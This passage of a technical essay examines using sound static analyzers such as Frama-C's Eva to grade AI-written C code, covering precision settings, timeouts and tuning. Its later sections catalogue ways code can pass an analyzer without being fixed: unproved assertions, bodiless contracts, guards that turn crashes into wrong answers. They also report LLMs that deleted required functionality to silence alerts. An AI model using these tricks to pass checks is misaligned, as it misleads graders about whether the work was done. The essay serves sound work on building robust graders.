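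Mopsa, which uses abstract interpretation as Eva does, accounted for four of the 19 missed errors. In one case, a program calls a helper function that divides 1 by 65,535. The result rounds down to 0, which leads to the error. Mopsa declared the program safe, but not when the division was written directly in the main function. Coding style can therefore affect missed errors as well as false alarms.

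In *Interrogation Testing of Program Analyzers for Soundness and Precision Issues*, Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues (2024) searched for contradictions between an analyzer's results on related programs. For example, narrowing an input's range only removes possible executions, so an assertion that held before must still hold. They found 24 issues in eight analyzers, 16 of them missed errors. Two were in Mopsa and three in Clam, another tool based on abstract interpretation. The developers fixed one of the Mopsa bugs by changing a single line that added two intervals instead of multiplying them. Goalard and colleagues helped fix another 14 bugs in Goblint and Mopsa after comparing the two analyzers' results check by check.

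The 2024 studies show that tools of this kind can miss errors. Their counts can't be turned into a value for *m*, because the studies did not test Eva, Astrée or IKOS and spent months searching for programs that trigger bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) also reports soundness bugs in major commercial tools that check whether a hardware design matches its description in C.

For Eva and Astrée, the best evidence is the NIST evaluation described earlier, in which Black and Walia would have disqualified a tool for a single incorrect finding. Eva missed none of the 18,826 buggy sites in its comparison. If those sites were independent, random samples, the share of sites it misses would be below about 1 in 6,000 with 95% confidence. Juliet's programs are too repetitive and simple for that figure to apply to AI-written code, but the result still suggests that missed errors are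 much rarer than false alarms for the kinds of errors Eva checks.

That evidence applies to the settings NIST used. Fleischmann and colleagues varied the analyzers' options and found issues that did not occur with the default configuration. One of the missed errors in Mopsa came from Apron, a library of abstract domains that Eva can also use. Additional domains can remove false alarms, but they add code that may contain mistakes. A grader who enables them can check for such mistakes by including programs with known errors in the test and confirming that the analyzer reports none of them as clean.

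## How precision settings change the score

Sound analyzers let the user trade time for precision. Eva has one overall precision level and many separate options, and each can change which correct programs raise no alarms. Unlike the options that redefine errors, these settings should change only the number of false alarms, and therefore every score based on alarms, without hiding any real error.

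### One library, two grades

In the Skein tutorial, Eva analyzes the hash library together with a short test that calls it. At the default settings, Eva raises several alarms about uninitialized memory. One concerns an array inside the library that a loop fills in four passes. Eva merges the passes, so its result for the array still includes the possibility that the elements are uninitialized, as they were before the loop.

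Bühler and colleagues add an annotation above the loop that makes Eva analyze the four passes one by one, and three alarms disappear. They then raise the overall precision to level 3 on a scale from 0 to 11, where the default lies between 0 and 1. Only the real alarm remains, caused by the wrong hash length in the test, and higher levels do not remove it. Once they correct the length, Eva raises no alarms at level 3, and the eight bytes it computes for the hash match those the compiled program prints.

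Suppose a model had written the library and the grader had written the test. If the grader counts only alarms inside the library, the same C code fails at the default settings and passes at level 3. If the grader counts alarms in the whole program, the library fails at both settings, and at level 3 it fails only because of the grader's mistake in the test.

Level 3 also makes the real alarm easier to recognize, since Eva finds that the first byte of the hash is 200 and that the other seven are definitely uninitialized. Skein suits Eva well, though, because it does not allocate memory dynamically and calls few library functions.

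### What the overall level sets

Maroneze (2019) explains in *Question on new -eva-precision option in 19* that the `-eva-precision` level only sets other options to predefined values. An option the user sets by hand keeps its value. The table shows the main predefined values in the source code of Frama-C 30.0.

| Option | What it controls | Default | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
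| `-eva-auto-loop-unroll` | Longest simple loop that Eva analyzes pass by pass | 0 | 64 | 192 | 1,024 |
| `-eva-slevel` | States kept separate at each point | 0 | 35 | 160 | 5,000 |
| `-eva-partition-history` | Earlier branchings kept separate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `-eva-ilevel` | Largest set of integers stored exactly | 8 | 24 | 64 | 256 |
| `-eva-plevel` | Array elements updated one by one | 200 | 70 | 200 | 2,000 |
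| `-eva-subdivide-non-linear` | Splits of a variable's range within one expression | 0 | 60 | 120 | 220 |
| `-eva-domains` | Added domains | None | Symbolic locations, equality, gauges | Also octagons | Same as level 6 |

Analyzing a loop pass by pass is called *unrolling*. Automatic unrolling handles loops whose number of passes Eva can easily bound, and it unrolls each one completely or not at all. Unrolling more passes takes more computation, and Bühler and colleagues recommend a limit of up to a few hundred passes for most programs.

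Any limit on loop passes creates a threshold, which is 96 passes at level 4 and 128 at level 5. A program that loops over 90 items can therefore raise no alarms at level 4, while the same program for 100 items raises a false one.

The *slevel* is more flexible but harder to predict. It is the number of states from different execution paths that Eva may keep separate at a point before it starts to merge them. Each pass of a loop adds a state, and so can each branch. The manual's example is a pair of nested loops, shown here with different variable names:

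```c
int row, col, grid[5][10];

void main(void) {
    for (row = 0; row < 5; row++)
        for (col = 0; col < 10; col++)
            grid[row][col] = 1;
}
```

With an slevel of 55, Eva finds that all 50 elements are 1. With an slevel of 28, it finds this for only the first 26 elements and allows both 0 and 1 for the other 24. At the lower setting, Eva therefore raises a false alarm if the program later divides by `grid[4][0]`, though neither setting produces an alarm for division by `grid[0][0]`.

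A single loop with *m* passes needs an slevel of *m* + 1. Other loops and `if` statements multiply the number of paths, so the number of states needed for a loop with branches can grow exponentially. Bühler and colleagues warn that small changes in a program's control flow can alter how Eva uses up the slevel. If two models write the same loop but one adds an extra `if`, that `if` may use up the states Eva needed to avoid a false alarm.

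### Cases, sets and domains

Keeping branches apart lets Eva reason by cases, as a person would in this example:

```c
if (n > 0) { d = n; ok = 1; }
else       { d = 0; ok = 0; }
if (ok)
    r = 100 / d;
```

The division is safe because `ok` is 1 only if `d` is positive. By default, Eva joins the two branches, so `d` can be 0 or more and `ok` can be 0 or 1. Eva then can't use the test on `ok` to rule out `d` being 0, so it raises a false alarm. With `-eva-partition-history 1`, Eva keeps the branches apart until after the next `if`. When `d` is 0, `ok` is also 0, so the program never reaches the division. A small slevel has the same effect here.

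Each increase in the history option can double the analysis time, or more than double it when the code contains a `switch` statement. Bühler and colleagues find that a value of 1 is usually enough.

Eva can also analyze each value of an expression as a separate case. For the sorted table of twelve numbers, where Eva computed a negative difference between neighbors, an annotation can make Eva analyze the eleven possible indexes one at a time. Eva then reads the exact pair of numbers for each index and finds that the difference is never negative. By default, Eva cancels the split if the expression has more than 100 possible values.

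The limit on set size matters when the possible values have gaps. In one of the manual's examples, a function returns one of twelve numbers from a table, ranging from 2 to 31. Eva stores the result as the interval [2..31] under the default limit of eight, but stores the twelve numbers exactly if the limit is 16. The table does not contain 4, so dividing by the result minus 4 is safe, but Eva raises a false alarm under the default limit.

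The array limit applies when a program writes to an element whose index Eva cannot determine exactly. If the range of possible indexes is larger than the limit, Eva approximates the update instead of changing each element separately. The limit does not affect most programs, but it can affect those with large arrays or matrices.

Splitting a variable's range helps with expressions such as `x * x + 1`. Eva evaluates the square separately for `x` in [-10..0] and in [0..10] and gets [0..100] both times, so the false division alarm on that expression disappears. This slows the analysis only slightly, and Bühler and colleagues consider a limit of several hundred splits usable even on large programs.

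Adding domains also favors some coding styles over others. In version 30.0, the octagon domain is enabled from level 5 but tracks relations across function calls only from level 7, so helper functions can still cause false alarms at levels 5 and 6.

No precision level turns on the sign domain, so even level 11 would probably raise the false alarm on NIST's guarded division. The manual describes this domain as rarely useful, but it removed 308 false alarms on Juliet.

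Two other gaps matter more for ordinary C programs. The precision levels don't change the options for dynamic memory, so by default Eva still uses one shared description for repeated allocations by the same call. They also leave the limit on recursive calls at 0, so Eva relies on a specification for every recursive call and warns that the analysis is incomplete.

The manual illustrates this with a recursive `factorial` function. With a limit of 10, Eva analyzes `factorial(8)` completely, without a warning. At the default limit, it takes the inner call's result from a specification that does not restrict its value, so the multiplication should trigger an overflow alarm, even though the factorial of 8 is only 40,320. A grader whose tasks are likely to involve recursion has to raise this limit separately from the level.

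### Why more effort can bring more alarms

A higher precision level can make some settings less precise. Level 3, for example, lowers the array limit from its default of 200 to 70. If a program writes to an unknown element of a 100-element array, the default settings update each element separately, while level 3 approximates. Levels 1 to 3 also allow widening to start earlier than the default does. Their other settings usually make up for this, but are not guaranteed to for every program.

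According to Bühler and colleagues, a new domain can also interact unpredictably with the slevel and sometimes cause new alarms. A few lines before this warning, however, they recommend enabling the added domains from the start and describe longer analysis as the only downside.

Widening is another cause, because it changes only the bounds that grew during a pass. In the following loop, `more` and `next` are functions whose results the analyzer cannot predict, and `a` is an array with ten elements:

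```c
/* x is 0 or 1 here */
while (more())
    if (next())
        x = 2;
y = a[x];
```

Suppose one analysis has the exact interval for `x` before the loop, and a less precise one has a slightly larger interval.

| | Exact start | Imprecise start |
|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | [0..1] | [0..2] |
| After one pass and the join | [0..2] | [0..2] |
| After widening | [0..∞] | [0..2] |
| Result for `a[x]` | False alarm | No alarm |

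With the exact start, the upper bound grows from 1 to 2, so widening replaces it with infinity, and later passes cannot lower it. Widening changes nothing with the imprecise start because no bound grows. Widening is therefore not *monotone*, meaning that a smaller starting set can lead to a larger final set. Eva avoids the problem in this short example because by default it does not widen before the third round, but a longer loop can have the same problem.

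Mansur, Mariano and colleagues (2020) observed the effect of maximum precision in analyzing real code in *Automatically Tailoring Static Analysis to Custom Usage Scenarios*. They used Crab, a framework for building analyzers based on abstract interpretation, on 120 files from six C projects, including curl, Git and Redis. The files contained 5,557 checks for division by zero, integer overflow, buffer overflow and use of freed memory.

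For each file, the tool tAIlor tried about 40 configurations and kept the one that proved the most checks within five minutes. Its evaluation compared these choices with a configuration that combined the six most precise domains and set every other option to its most precise value.

| Result of the most precise configuration | Files | Checks it proved | Checks the tailored configurations proved |
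|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within 5 minutes | 86 | 534 | 618 |
| Finished within 30 minutes | 13 | 98 | 119 |
| Ran out of memory (264 GB) | 21 | – | – |

On the 86 files where time was not a problem, the tailored configurations proved 16% more checks than the most precise configuration. Mansur and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Numbers in one of the domains may have become too large, in which case analyzers typically discard the relation, or the more precise domains may have lost information because they widen differently. Selection also helped, since tAIlor could pick the best of 40 attempts for each file, while the most precise configuration had only one.

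Higher precision settings can also add true alarms. Eva raises alarms only in the recursive calls it analyzes, so a higher recursion limit can reveal an error that the default analysis did not reach. The alarm count can also rise even if Eva proves exactly the same things, because precision level 0 turns off the final step that removes redundant alarms.

Raising the precision setting often has no effect. In the configuration for a collection of C tests, the developers of Frama-C noted that precision levels above 3, including 11, changed nothing.

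### Timeouts and missing verdicts

A more precise analysis takes longer, and if it does not finish, it gives no verdict. With a limit of five minutes per file, a grader using the most precise Crab configuration would have had no verdict on 34 of the 120 files (28%). Programs can respond very differently to the same increase in analysis effort, as two files from the study show.

| File | Default | Tailored | Most precise |
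|---|---|---|---|
| FFmpeg, 45 checks | 17 proved in 0.35 seconds | 22 proved in 0.57 seconds | 26 proved in over 6 minutes |
| curl, 33 checks | 2 proved in 0.23 seconds | 8 proved in 7.6 seconds | Unfinished after 15 minutes |

As precision increases, the proved share for the FFmpeg file rises from 38% to 49% and then to 58%, with no change to the code. For the curl file, it rises from 6% to 24%, and then the analysis times out at the highest setting. A grader who counts a timeout as a failure would give the curl file its lowest grade at that setting.

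The share of timeouts also depends on the machine. Mansur and colleagues used a 32-core server with 264 GB of memory, and 21 files still exhausted the memory. On a smaller computer, more files would probably have failed. Long and complicated programs are more likely to reach a limit, so timeouts add to the penalty for length that false alarms already cause.

### Automatic tuning

Eva and Astrée do not select settings automatically for each program. Goblint has a simple mechanism that switches techniques on or off before the analysis starts, based on the form of the code, but it does not change them afterward.

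Researchers have built an automatic tuner for Eva that revises its choices. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of each option. It draws a set of values, runs Eva, and uses the results to adjust the distributions, so that later draws favor settings that worked well. When the time budget runs out, it returns the best settings it found.

tAIlor searches in a similar way but scores each configuration with an explicit formula. If *w* checks out of *W* remain unproved, and the analysis takes time *r* out of a limit *R*, then

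cost = (*w* + *r*/*R*) / *W*

A configuration that exceeds the limit has an infinite cost. Since *r*/*R* is at most 1, time can outweigh an unproved check only in the extreme case. Otherwise, it decides between configurations that prove the same number of checks. The search first looks for good domains, because they have the largest effect, and then varies the other settings.

Crab proved nearly twice as many checks with the best configuration for each file as with its default settings, which its designer had tuned over years on a large set of programs. Even random sampling clearly beat the default. But the default proved a few checks that the tailored configurations missed.

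These gains do not translate directly into fewer false alarms. Crab analyzed each function without information from its callers, so some of the unproved checks may fail for inputs that the callers never pass.

The best settings varied so widely between files that no single setting would have suited them all equally well. No domain accounted for more than 18% of those in the best configurations, and about half of the files needed two or three configurations in sequence. Astrée and IKOS have the same general structure as Crab, according to Mansur and colleagues, so the choice of domains affects their results too. Blanchet and colleagues automated the choice of some settings in Astrée, such as which groups of variables a relational domain should track together.

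A tuner should be allowed to change only some options. Frama-C's *Parameters* separates the options that can affect the correctness of an analysis from those that affect only its precision. One option in the first group, `-eva-initialized-locals`, treats every local variable as initialized. The test program for Skein stores the hash in a local array, so this option would remove the real alarm, and a tuner that minimizes alarms would choose it if allowed.

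The second group is not completely safe either, because in version 30.0 it includes `-eva-hierarchical-convergence`, a hidden experimental option labeled unsound in its own description. A grader should therefore give the tuner a short list of permitted options.

### Choosing settings for a grade

The simplest choice is one fixed setting for all programs, such as level 3. This takes little work, is easy to reproduce, and prevents the grader from giving one model's programs extra attention. But the same setting can be more precise on some programs than on others. It favors code that fits its limits and abstract domains, so it can rank models by coding style. The grader should choose the setting using programs that are not being graded, since tuning it on one model's code would give that model an advantage.

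Alternatively, the grader can run every program at the default level, then rerun those that still have alarms at increasing precision levels of 3, 6 and 11, with the same total time limit for each program. Because every run is sound, a program passes if any complete run raises no alarms, even if a later run times out or raises a new false alarm.

The grader can also combine runs that each leave some alarms. If no site has an alarm in every run, the program is free of the errors the analyzer checks for. This is because every complete, sound run must raise an alarm at the first operation that goes wrong in a failing execution, since nothing has failed before that point. All runs must use the same harness and the same definition of an error. In its evaluation of Eva, NIST did the opposite and kept an alarm if any of four runs raised it. That suited a search for missed bugs but would make grading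 less accurate.

tAIlor uses a related idea when it runs several configurations in sequence. Checks that one configuration proves become assumptions for the next, which can help it prove more.

An escalating series of precision settings reduces the effect of coding style on the score, but it takes more computing time for weak models, because a faulty program keeps raising alarms at every setting and often uses up its whole time limit. If 400 of 1,000 programs keep their alarms and the limit is ten minutes, those programs alone can take 67 hours of computing time. The time limit also makes the result depend on the machine. A grader who needs reproducible results can run all models' programs on the same computer, with nothing else running.

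Tuning each program separately can remove the most false alarms, but it is fair only if every program gets the same amount of tuning. If an expert spends an hour on one model's programs and five minutes on another's, the scores partly reflect the expert's effort. An automatic tuner avoids this problem but can be slow. With a limit of five minutes per analysis, tAIlor took 16 minutes per file on average, which is about 11 days for 1,000 programs on one machine. Random choices in the tuner's search can also change the result, so the grader has to fix and publish the random seed.

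A tuned configuration can remain useful when a model revises its program. Mansur and colleagues took the best configuration for an old version of each of 60 files and applied it to up to 50 later versions. For about three quarters of the files, the old configuration did at least as well as a newly tuned one. For the rest, it proved 22% fewer checks on average.

The escalating series is the best compromise for comparing models. It applies the same rule to every program, and its score never falls as the grader adds runs. Publishing the score from the first run as well shows how much of the final score depends on the later runs.

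### What to publish with the score

A precision level means little without the analyzer's version, because the settings behind it can change. Maroneze's *Merge branch 'fix/eva/meta-option-precision' into 'master'* adjusted these settings. It lists an slevel of 50 at level 3 and 10,000 at level 11, while version 30.0 has 35 and 5,000. Improvements can also disturb comparisons. Frama-C's *[Eva] Reverts a fix of a precision bug on -eva-partition-history* withdrew a fix, though the developers considered it correct, because it significantly changed the option's behavior on some case studies.

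Anyone who wants to repeat or compare a score therefore needs the following information:

- **The version** of the analyzer and of any external library it uses for its domains.
- **All options**, including those that the precision level sets. Running `frama-c -eva -eva-precision 3` without a program prints them.
- **The harness**, the target platform, and any annotations, which need rules of their own if the graded model writes them.
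- **The limits on time and memory**, the machine, and the number of programs from each model that reached a limit.
- **The way the settings were chosen**, with the programs used for tuning, the order of the runs in a series, and the random seed of an automatic tuner.

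## Whether grading rewards code written to suit the analyzer

A developer might use grades to influence code by generating ten solutions and keeping one that draws no alarms, sending the alarms back to the model for repair, or training the model on its grades. Each of these practices rewards any change that removes an alarm, whether or not the change improves the program.

Even when analyzer reports are used only to choose among finished solutions, more false alarms make the choice favor code that does too little. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 solutions are correct, 10 contain a runtime error, and 10 avoid the hard part of the task, for example by always returning 0. The evasive solutions cannot cause a runtime error, so all 10 are clean. If half of the correct solutions draw false alarms, 50 solutions are clean and 20% of those are evasive. If 90% of the correct solutions draw false alarms,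 only 18 solutions are clean, and more than half of those are evasive.

### Ways to remove an alarm

Suppose a task asks for a function that divides an amount equally among a group and returns −1 if the group is empty. The harness gives Eva the ranges from the task: 0 to 1,000,000 for the amount and 0 to 100 for the number of people. A model writes:

```c
int share(int total, int people) {
    return total / people;
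}
```

Eva raises a true alarm because `people` can be 0. One line before the division fixes the bug:

```c
if (people == 0) return -1;
```

After this test, the interval for `people` is [1..100], and Eva proves the division safe. A different line has the same effect on the report:

```c
if (people == 0) people = 1;
```

The function now returns the full amount for an empty group. This guard has turned a crash into a wrong answer, which can do more harm because it is easier to overlook. Eva raises no alarm for either version and reaches every statement in both. Only a test with an empty group, or a formal specification of the result, can distinguish the two versions.

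Other changes start from correct code that draws a false alarm. Some of them make the code plainer:

```c
for (int i = 0; i != 100; i++) sum += a[i];   /* before */
for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++)  sum += a[i];   /* after */
```

Both loops add up the 100 elements of `a`. In a plain interval analysis, widening can raise the upper bound of `i` to infinity. The test `i != 100` cannot lower it again, so the analyzer reports an alarm at `a[i]`. The test `i < 100` brings the index back to [0..99]. It also protects against later mistakes. If a programmer changes the step from 1 to 3, `i` goes from 99 to 102, and the loop with `!=` runs past the end of the array.

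A redundant guard removes a false alarm without making anything plainer:

```c
int d = x * x + 1;    /* x is between -10 and 10 */
if (d > 0) r = 100 / d;
else       r = 0;
```

The guard is unnecessary, since `d` is always at least 1. But Eva computes [-99..101] for `d` by default, and the guard narrows this to [1..101]. The results stay the same and the program runs only slightly slower. But the code now has a branch that no test can reach, and a reviewer may spend time working out when `d` could be negative.

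A model can also remove alarms by giving up part of what the program does. Here it replaces allocated memory with a fixed array:

```c
struct message *m = malloc(n * sizeof *m);    /* before */

static struct message m[100];                 /* after */
if (n > 100) return -1;
```

Eva can analyze the fixed array more precisely. If the task sets a limit of 100 messages, the program loses no required functionality. Otherwise, the program rejects a batch of 101 messages that the original version could have stored.

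### Silence without a proof

In the examples so far, Eva proves that the changed code is safe. An annotation can remove an alarm without any such proof:

```c
//@ assert people > 0;
return total / people;
```

Compilers ignore this line because it is a comment, so the program still crashes for an empty group. Eva cannot prove the assertion, so it marks it as unknown, continues with `people` in [1..100] and raises no alarm at the division. Bühler and colleagues explain that Eva relies on the user to establish the assertion by other means. Eva's summary lists the assertion under logical properties, separately from the alarms, so a script that reads only the number of alarms would pass the program.

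Loop invariants can have the same effect. In an example from the manual, a pointer moves through an array of 15 elements, and Eva cannot rule out a write just past the end. An invariant that limits the pointer removes the alarm, but the safety of the write then depends on the invariant, which Eva does not prove.

Some assertions remove false alarms without hiding anything. The manual also gives an example in which the assertion `x <= 0 || x >= 0` precedes the calculation of `x * x`. The assertion is always true and leaves nothing to prove, but it makes Eva analyze the two cases separately if the slevel is at least 2. Eva then finds that the square is never negative.

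Function contracts are harder to spot. A model could declare a helper function and promise a result without writing the function's body:

```c
/*@ assigns \result \from people;
    ensures 1 <= \result <= 100; */
int at_least_one(int people);
```

If the program divides by this function's result, Eva raises no alarm because it assumes that the promise holds. Eva normally reports no status for the promise, so the summary shows no unproved property. Coverage doesn't reveal the gap either, because Eva's count ignores functions without a body. The log does record that Eva used a specification. Compiling and linking the program also exposes the missing body, provided the grader links exactly the files that Eva analyzed.

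Recursion can hide an error even when Eva reaches every statement:

```c
void show(int n) {
    printf("%d\n", 100 / n);
    if (n > 0) show(n - 1);
}
```

The call `show(5)` prints five numbers and then divides by zero. At the default recursion limit of 0, Eva analyzes only the outer call, where `n` is 5, so it raises no alarm. It does warn that the analysis is incomplete, or reports an error if the model has not written a specification for the recursive calls. A grader therefore has to check the errors and warnings as well as the alarms before treating a result as clean.

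Raising the limit to ten would reveal the division by zero, but a higher limit doesn't always help. Bühler and colleagues give a function that computes the remainder of a division by 3 and needs at most three recursive calls. Eva cannot determine from the function's test when the recursion ends, so it still uses the specification instead.

Code that Eva never reaches draws no alarms either, and a simple mistake can cause this:

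```c
int i = 0;
while (i < 10)
    a[i] = 0;              /* i never changes */
return total / people;
```

The loop never ends, so Eva does not analyze the division, and statement coverage drops below 100%. Frama-C's Nonterm plug-in can also list the places where Eva has proved that execution never continues. Low coverage is a reason to inspect the code but does not prove a fault, because Eva also skips defensive branches that it has shown to be unnecessary.

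| Change | Effect on the program | Trace in Eva's output |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the bug | Removes the error | None |
| Making a bound explicit | Same results, often easier to review | None |
| Adding a redundant guard | Same results, more code | Usually none |
| Replacing a crash with a wrong answer | Hides the problem from users | None |
| Replacing allocated memory with a fixed array | May refuse valid inputs | None |
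| Adding an unproved assertion or invariant | None | A property with the status unknown |
| Omitting a function's body | Leaves the program incomplete | A message that Eva used a specification |
| Using recursion | Depends on the code | An error or warning about the recursive calls |
| Preventing Eva from reaching code | Depends on the cause | Lower coverage |

A grader can use Eva's output to find unproved claims and skipped code, but not to tell whether a change repaired the code or removed some of its function, because in both cases Eva has proved that the remaining code is safe.

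The simplest defense against unproved claims is to delete all ACSL comments from a submission before analyzing it. Deleting them does not change the compiled program. The grader can make an exception for annotations that only guide the analysis, such as an instruction to unroll a loop. Any assertion or invariant that stays needs a proof from Eva or WP.

The grader should write the contracts for the functions under test. Beg and colleagues found that LLMs often write annotations that are trivially true or too restrictive. A trivial assertion does no harm here, but a restrictive precondition, like those in *Seeking Specifications*, can exclude the inputs on which the code fails.

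### How models respond to pattern-matching analyzers

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire et al., 2026) measured how LLMs change a program when they receive an analyzer's findings. It tested three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. The models wrote Python code for three benchmarks. Analyzers flag most solutions to the 73 tasks in RiskyPy but few solutions to the 140 tasks in SecEvalPlus. The 84 tasks from BaxBench ask for server applications.

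The team's main method, Steering, runs the analyzer Semgrep on the program after every new line. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and a recommendation to the prompt. The model continues from the code that remains. The prompt also includes an instruction to put the task first if the recommendation contradicts it.

The team checked whether the final programs were secure without using Semgrep. It ran security tests for SecEvalPlus, launched real attacks on the running servers for BaxBench, and used an LLM as a judge for RiskyPy.

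BaxBench requires each server to listen on 0.0.0.0 so tests can reach it from outside its container. Semgrep flags this address as a risk. In 83 cases, Semgrep raised this alert on a task for which the model had written a working program without feedback. The models removed the required address in 79 of these cases, and two of the three models never kept it.

The figures for DeepSeek show how misleading the missing alerts were.

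| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash on BaxBench | Without feedback | With Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Semgrep | 34.1% | 3.6% |
| Successfully attacked | 32.1% | 22.2% |
| Working | 65.9% | 48.0% |
| Working and secure | 38.9% | 28.6% |

Semgrep flagged far fewer programs, and fewer attacks succeeded. But a server that accepts no outside connections blocks its users as well as attackers, and the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell by about ten percentage points.

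On RiskyPy, the team compared four feedback methods with unguided code for each of three models, making 12 comparisons. In all 12, the share of programs that worked and drew no alert from Semgrep or a second analyzer, Bandit, rose significantly, by 12 to 48 percentage points. According to the independent judge, the share of working and secure programs rose significantly in only 2, both with DeepSeek. These numbers exclude a fifth method, PromSec, which left only 1.4% of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's programs working.

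With 73 tasks, the study could have missed small improvements in security. That doesn't explain the whole difference, because the share of programs that both worked and were secure fell in 7 of the 12 comparisons. The judge is also imperfect. Two human experts who labeled 50 programs agreed with each other on only 33, and the judge gave the same verdict on 28 of those 33.

One of the four methods has the model repair a finished program until Semgrep reports nothing. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, this cut the share of flagged programs from 74% to 1.4%. Only 46.6% of the programs worked and drew no alert. Another 52% drew no alert but did not work, so a grader who counted only alerts would have seen an almost perfect result.

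Feedback worked best when the fix was local and the model was capable. A model can satisfy Semgrep's rule about Python's standard XML parser just by using a different parser. DeepSeek solved the security problem in 30 of 99 such cases and broke the program in 2. Removing `eval`, a function that runs text as code, usually means restructuring the program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 of these cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved 2 of 63 and broke 23.

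Models can also reject a mistaken alert. Semgrep flags requests to web addresses that a program determines at run time, but many RiskyPy tasks require such requests. DeepSeek kept the flagged behavior in about half of 73 cases. The three models had no coding-agent tools, so a current agent that can run its own tests may do better.

Semgrep and Bandit match patterns and, unlike Eva, are not sound, so these results carry over to Eva only in part. On SecEvalPlus, the two analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so a model can satisfy both and still leave most weaknesses in place. If Eva analyzes a program completely and leaves no alarms or unproved claims, the program has none of the errors Eva checks for, however many rounds of feedback it took.

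The loss of function would also occur when grading with Eva, because Eva would not detect a missing network address. Training a model against Eva would also reward it for finding bugs in Eva, since a faulty program that exploits one gets full marks.

### Rewriting programs for the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel provides evidence from a tool more like Eva, and it effectively applies the strict rule "pass only if clean". eBPF lets developers run their own programs inside the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Before the kernel loads such a program, a verifier follows its execution paths with abstract values and rejects the program if it cannot prove an operation safe.

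The verifier is meant to reject every unsafe program, although *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that bugs in it can let some through. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), the verifier also rejects programs with more than a million instructions, or 4,096 if the user lacks special privileges.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 changes in the eBPF projects Cilium, Aya and Katran. In every case, the verifier had rejected a safe program and the developers had to work around the rejection.

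| Type of workaround | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or simplifying a large program | 27 | Seven connected programs instead of two |
| Influencing the compiler's output | 22 | Reading a pointer with inline assembly |
| Helping the verifier keep track of values | 15 | Replacing a `goto` with a function |
| Avoiding a bug in the verifier | 9 | Changing a valid memory access |
| Rewriting a standard function | 1 | A separate version of `memcpy` |

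The cases add up to 74, apparently because they include two problems reported by other research projects. Jia and colleagues searched for the changes by keyword, so the numbers do not measure how often the verifier rejects safe programs.

The splitting example comes from BMC, a system that speeds up the data cache Memcached. BMC needed one program for incoming traffic and one for outgoing traffic, but its developers had to divide them into seven. Passing data between the parts can slow the system down. The developers also had to give up some function by limiting the size of the data that BMC could handle. The verifier's limits have since become looser.

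In Cilium, the compiler copied a pointer with a 32-bit instruction, and the verifier then treated the copy as an ordinary number. The developers wrapped the read in inline assembly so that the compiler would not alter it. This made the C code harder to read without fixing any bug in the program.

Another change in Cilium arguably improved the code. Two branches used `goto` to share a check, and the verifier lost track of a pointer where they met. The developers moved the check into a function and called it from both branches.

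Some of the eBPF verifier's rejections are correct. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from sources such as Stack Overflow questions and GitHub issues. They attribute 191 to bugs in the program and 44, or 19%, to the compiler, the environment or the verifier. They classified each case by where developers fixed it, so a safe program that needed a source-code workaround would presumably count as a bug. The share of correct programs may therefore be higher than 19%.

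Zheng and colleagues also tested whether LLMs can repair rejected programs. For each of 75 tasks, they gave a model the program and the verifier's log and allowed it one attempt. They then checked whether the result compiled, passed the verifier, passed a functional test and kept the intended behavior of the source code.

| Result | Qwen3.6 27B | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the verifier | 53 | 64 |
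| Accepted, but failed the functional test | 9 | 11 |
| Accepted, but failed the check of intended behavior | 22 | 25 |
| Passed everything | 22 | 28 |

More than half of the repairs that the verifier accepted were wrong (58% for Qwen and 56% for GLM). A grader relying on the verifier alone would score Qwen at 71% instead of 29%, and GLM at 85% instead of 37%. The samples are small, and the results do not show why the repairs failed. A model may have misunderstood the task, or it may have removed the code the verifier flagged.

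Zheng and colleagues built a tool, bpfix, that shows where in the program the verifier lost the fact it needed. With bpfix's explanation instead of the raw log, Qwen repaired 38 programs correctly. Among repairs the verifier accepted, the share that were wrong fell to 41% for Qwen and 45% for GLM.

Programs in everyday use can also pass the verifier with serious bugs. *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) reports nine such bugs in a set of 115 eBPF programs. One program sent an 84-byte record to the user after filling only part of it, and the unfilled part revealed secret kernel addresses. By design, the verifier allows privileged tracing programs to do this. In Meta's load balancer Katran, a programmer had written `=` instead of `==`, which changed a stored value instead of comparing it. The verifier accepts this because it is legal C and does not endanger the kernel.

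Dasu and colleagues use LLMs to translate such programs from C to Rust, and they do not accept the verifier's approval as evidence of a good translation. A separate analyzer rejects code that avoids Rust's safety features. Their system, Heimdall, then tries to prove that the translation behaves like the original, and it succeeded for 109 of the 115 programs.

This check can catch lost functionality that tests miss, but it needs an original program for comparison. A difference can also mean that the translation has fixed a bug, so someone still has to decide which version is right.

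A model may change a program even when instructed not to. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), an LLM supplies an expression that helps prove a loop ends. The prompt forbids changes to the program's logic, but the LLM sometimes made them anyway, so the system compares the returned program with the original before attempting the proof.

Gemini repaired files for the CASP dataset in a loop with feedback from Frama-C's WP plugin, and it could revise both the programs and the annotations, according to Beg and colleagues. A file could also, in principle, pass because Gemini had weakened its specification. CASP's creators also inspected the results by hand, which an automatic grader can't do.

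### The case for code that a tool can check

Holzmann, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, argues in *The Power of 10* that engineers should adapt their code to their analysis tools. The paper gives ten rules for safety-critical C programs. The first bans `goto` and recursion because simpler control flow makes analysis more powerful and often makes the code clearer. The tenth requires engineers to check every build with a static analyzer and leave no warnings. If correct code confuses the analyzer, they should rewrite it until its correctness is obvious.

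A good reason for this rule is that many of the same things make code hard for both people and analyzers to check. To see that a recursive function stops in time, or that two variables always change together, a reviewer also has to work out facts that the code does not state. Writing an explicit bound into the code saves both the reviewer and the analyzer that work.

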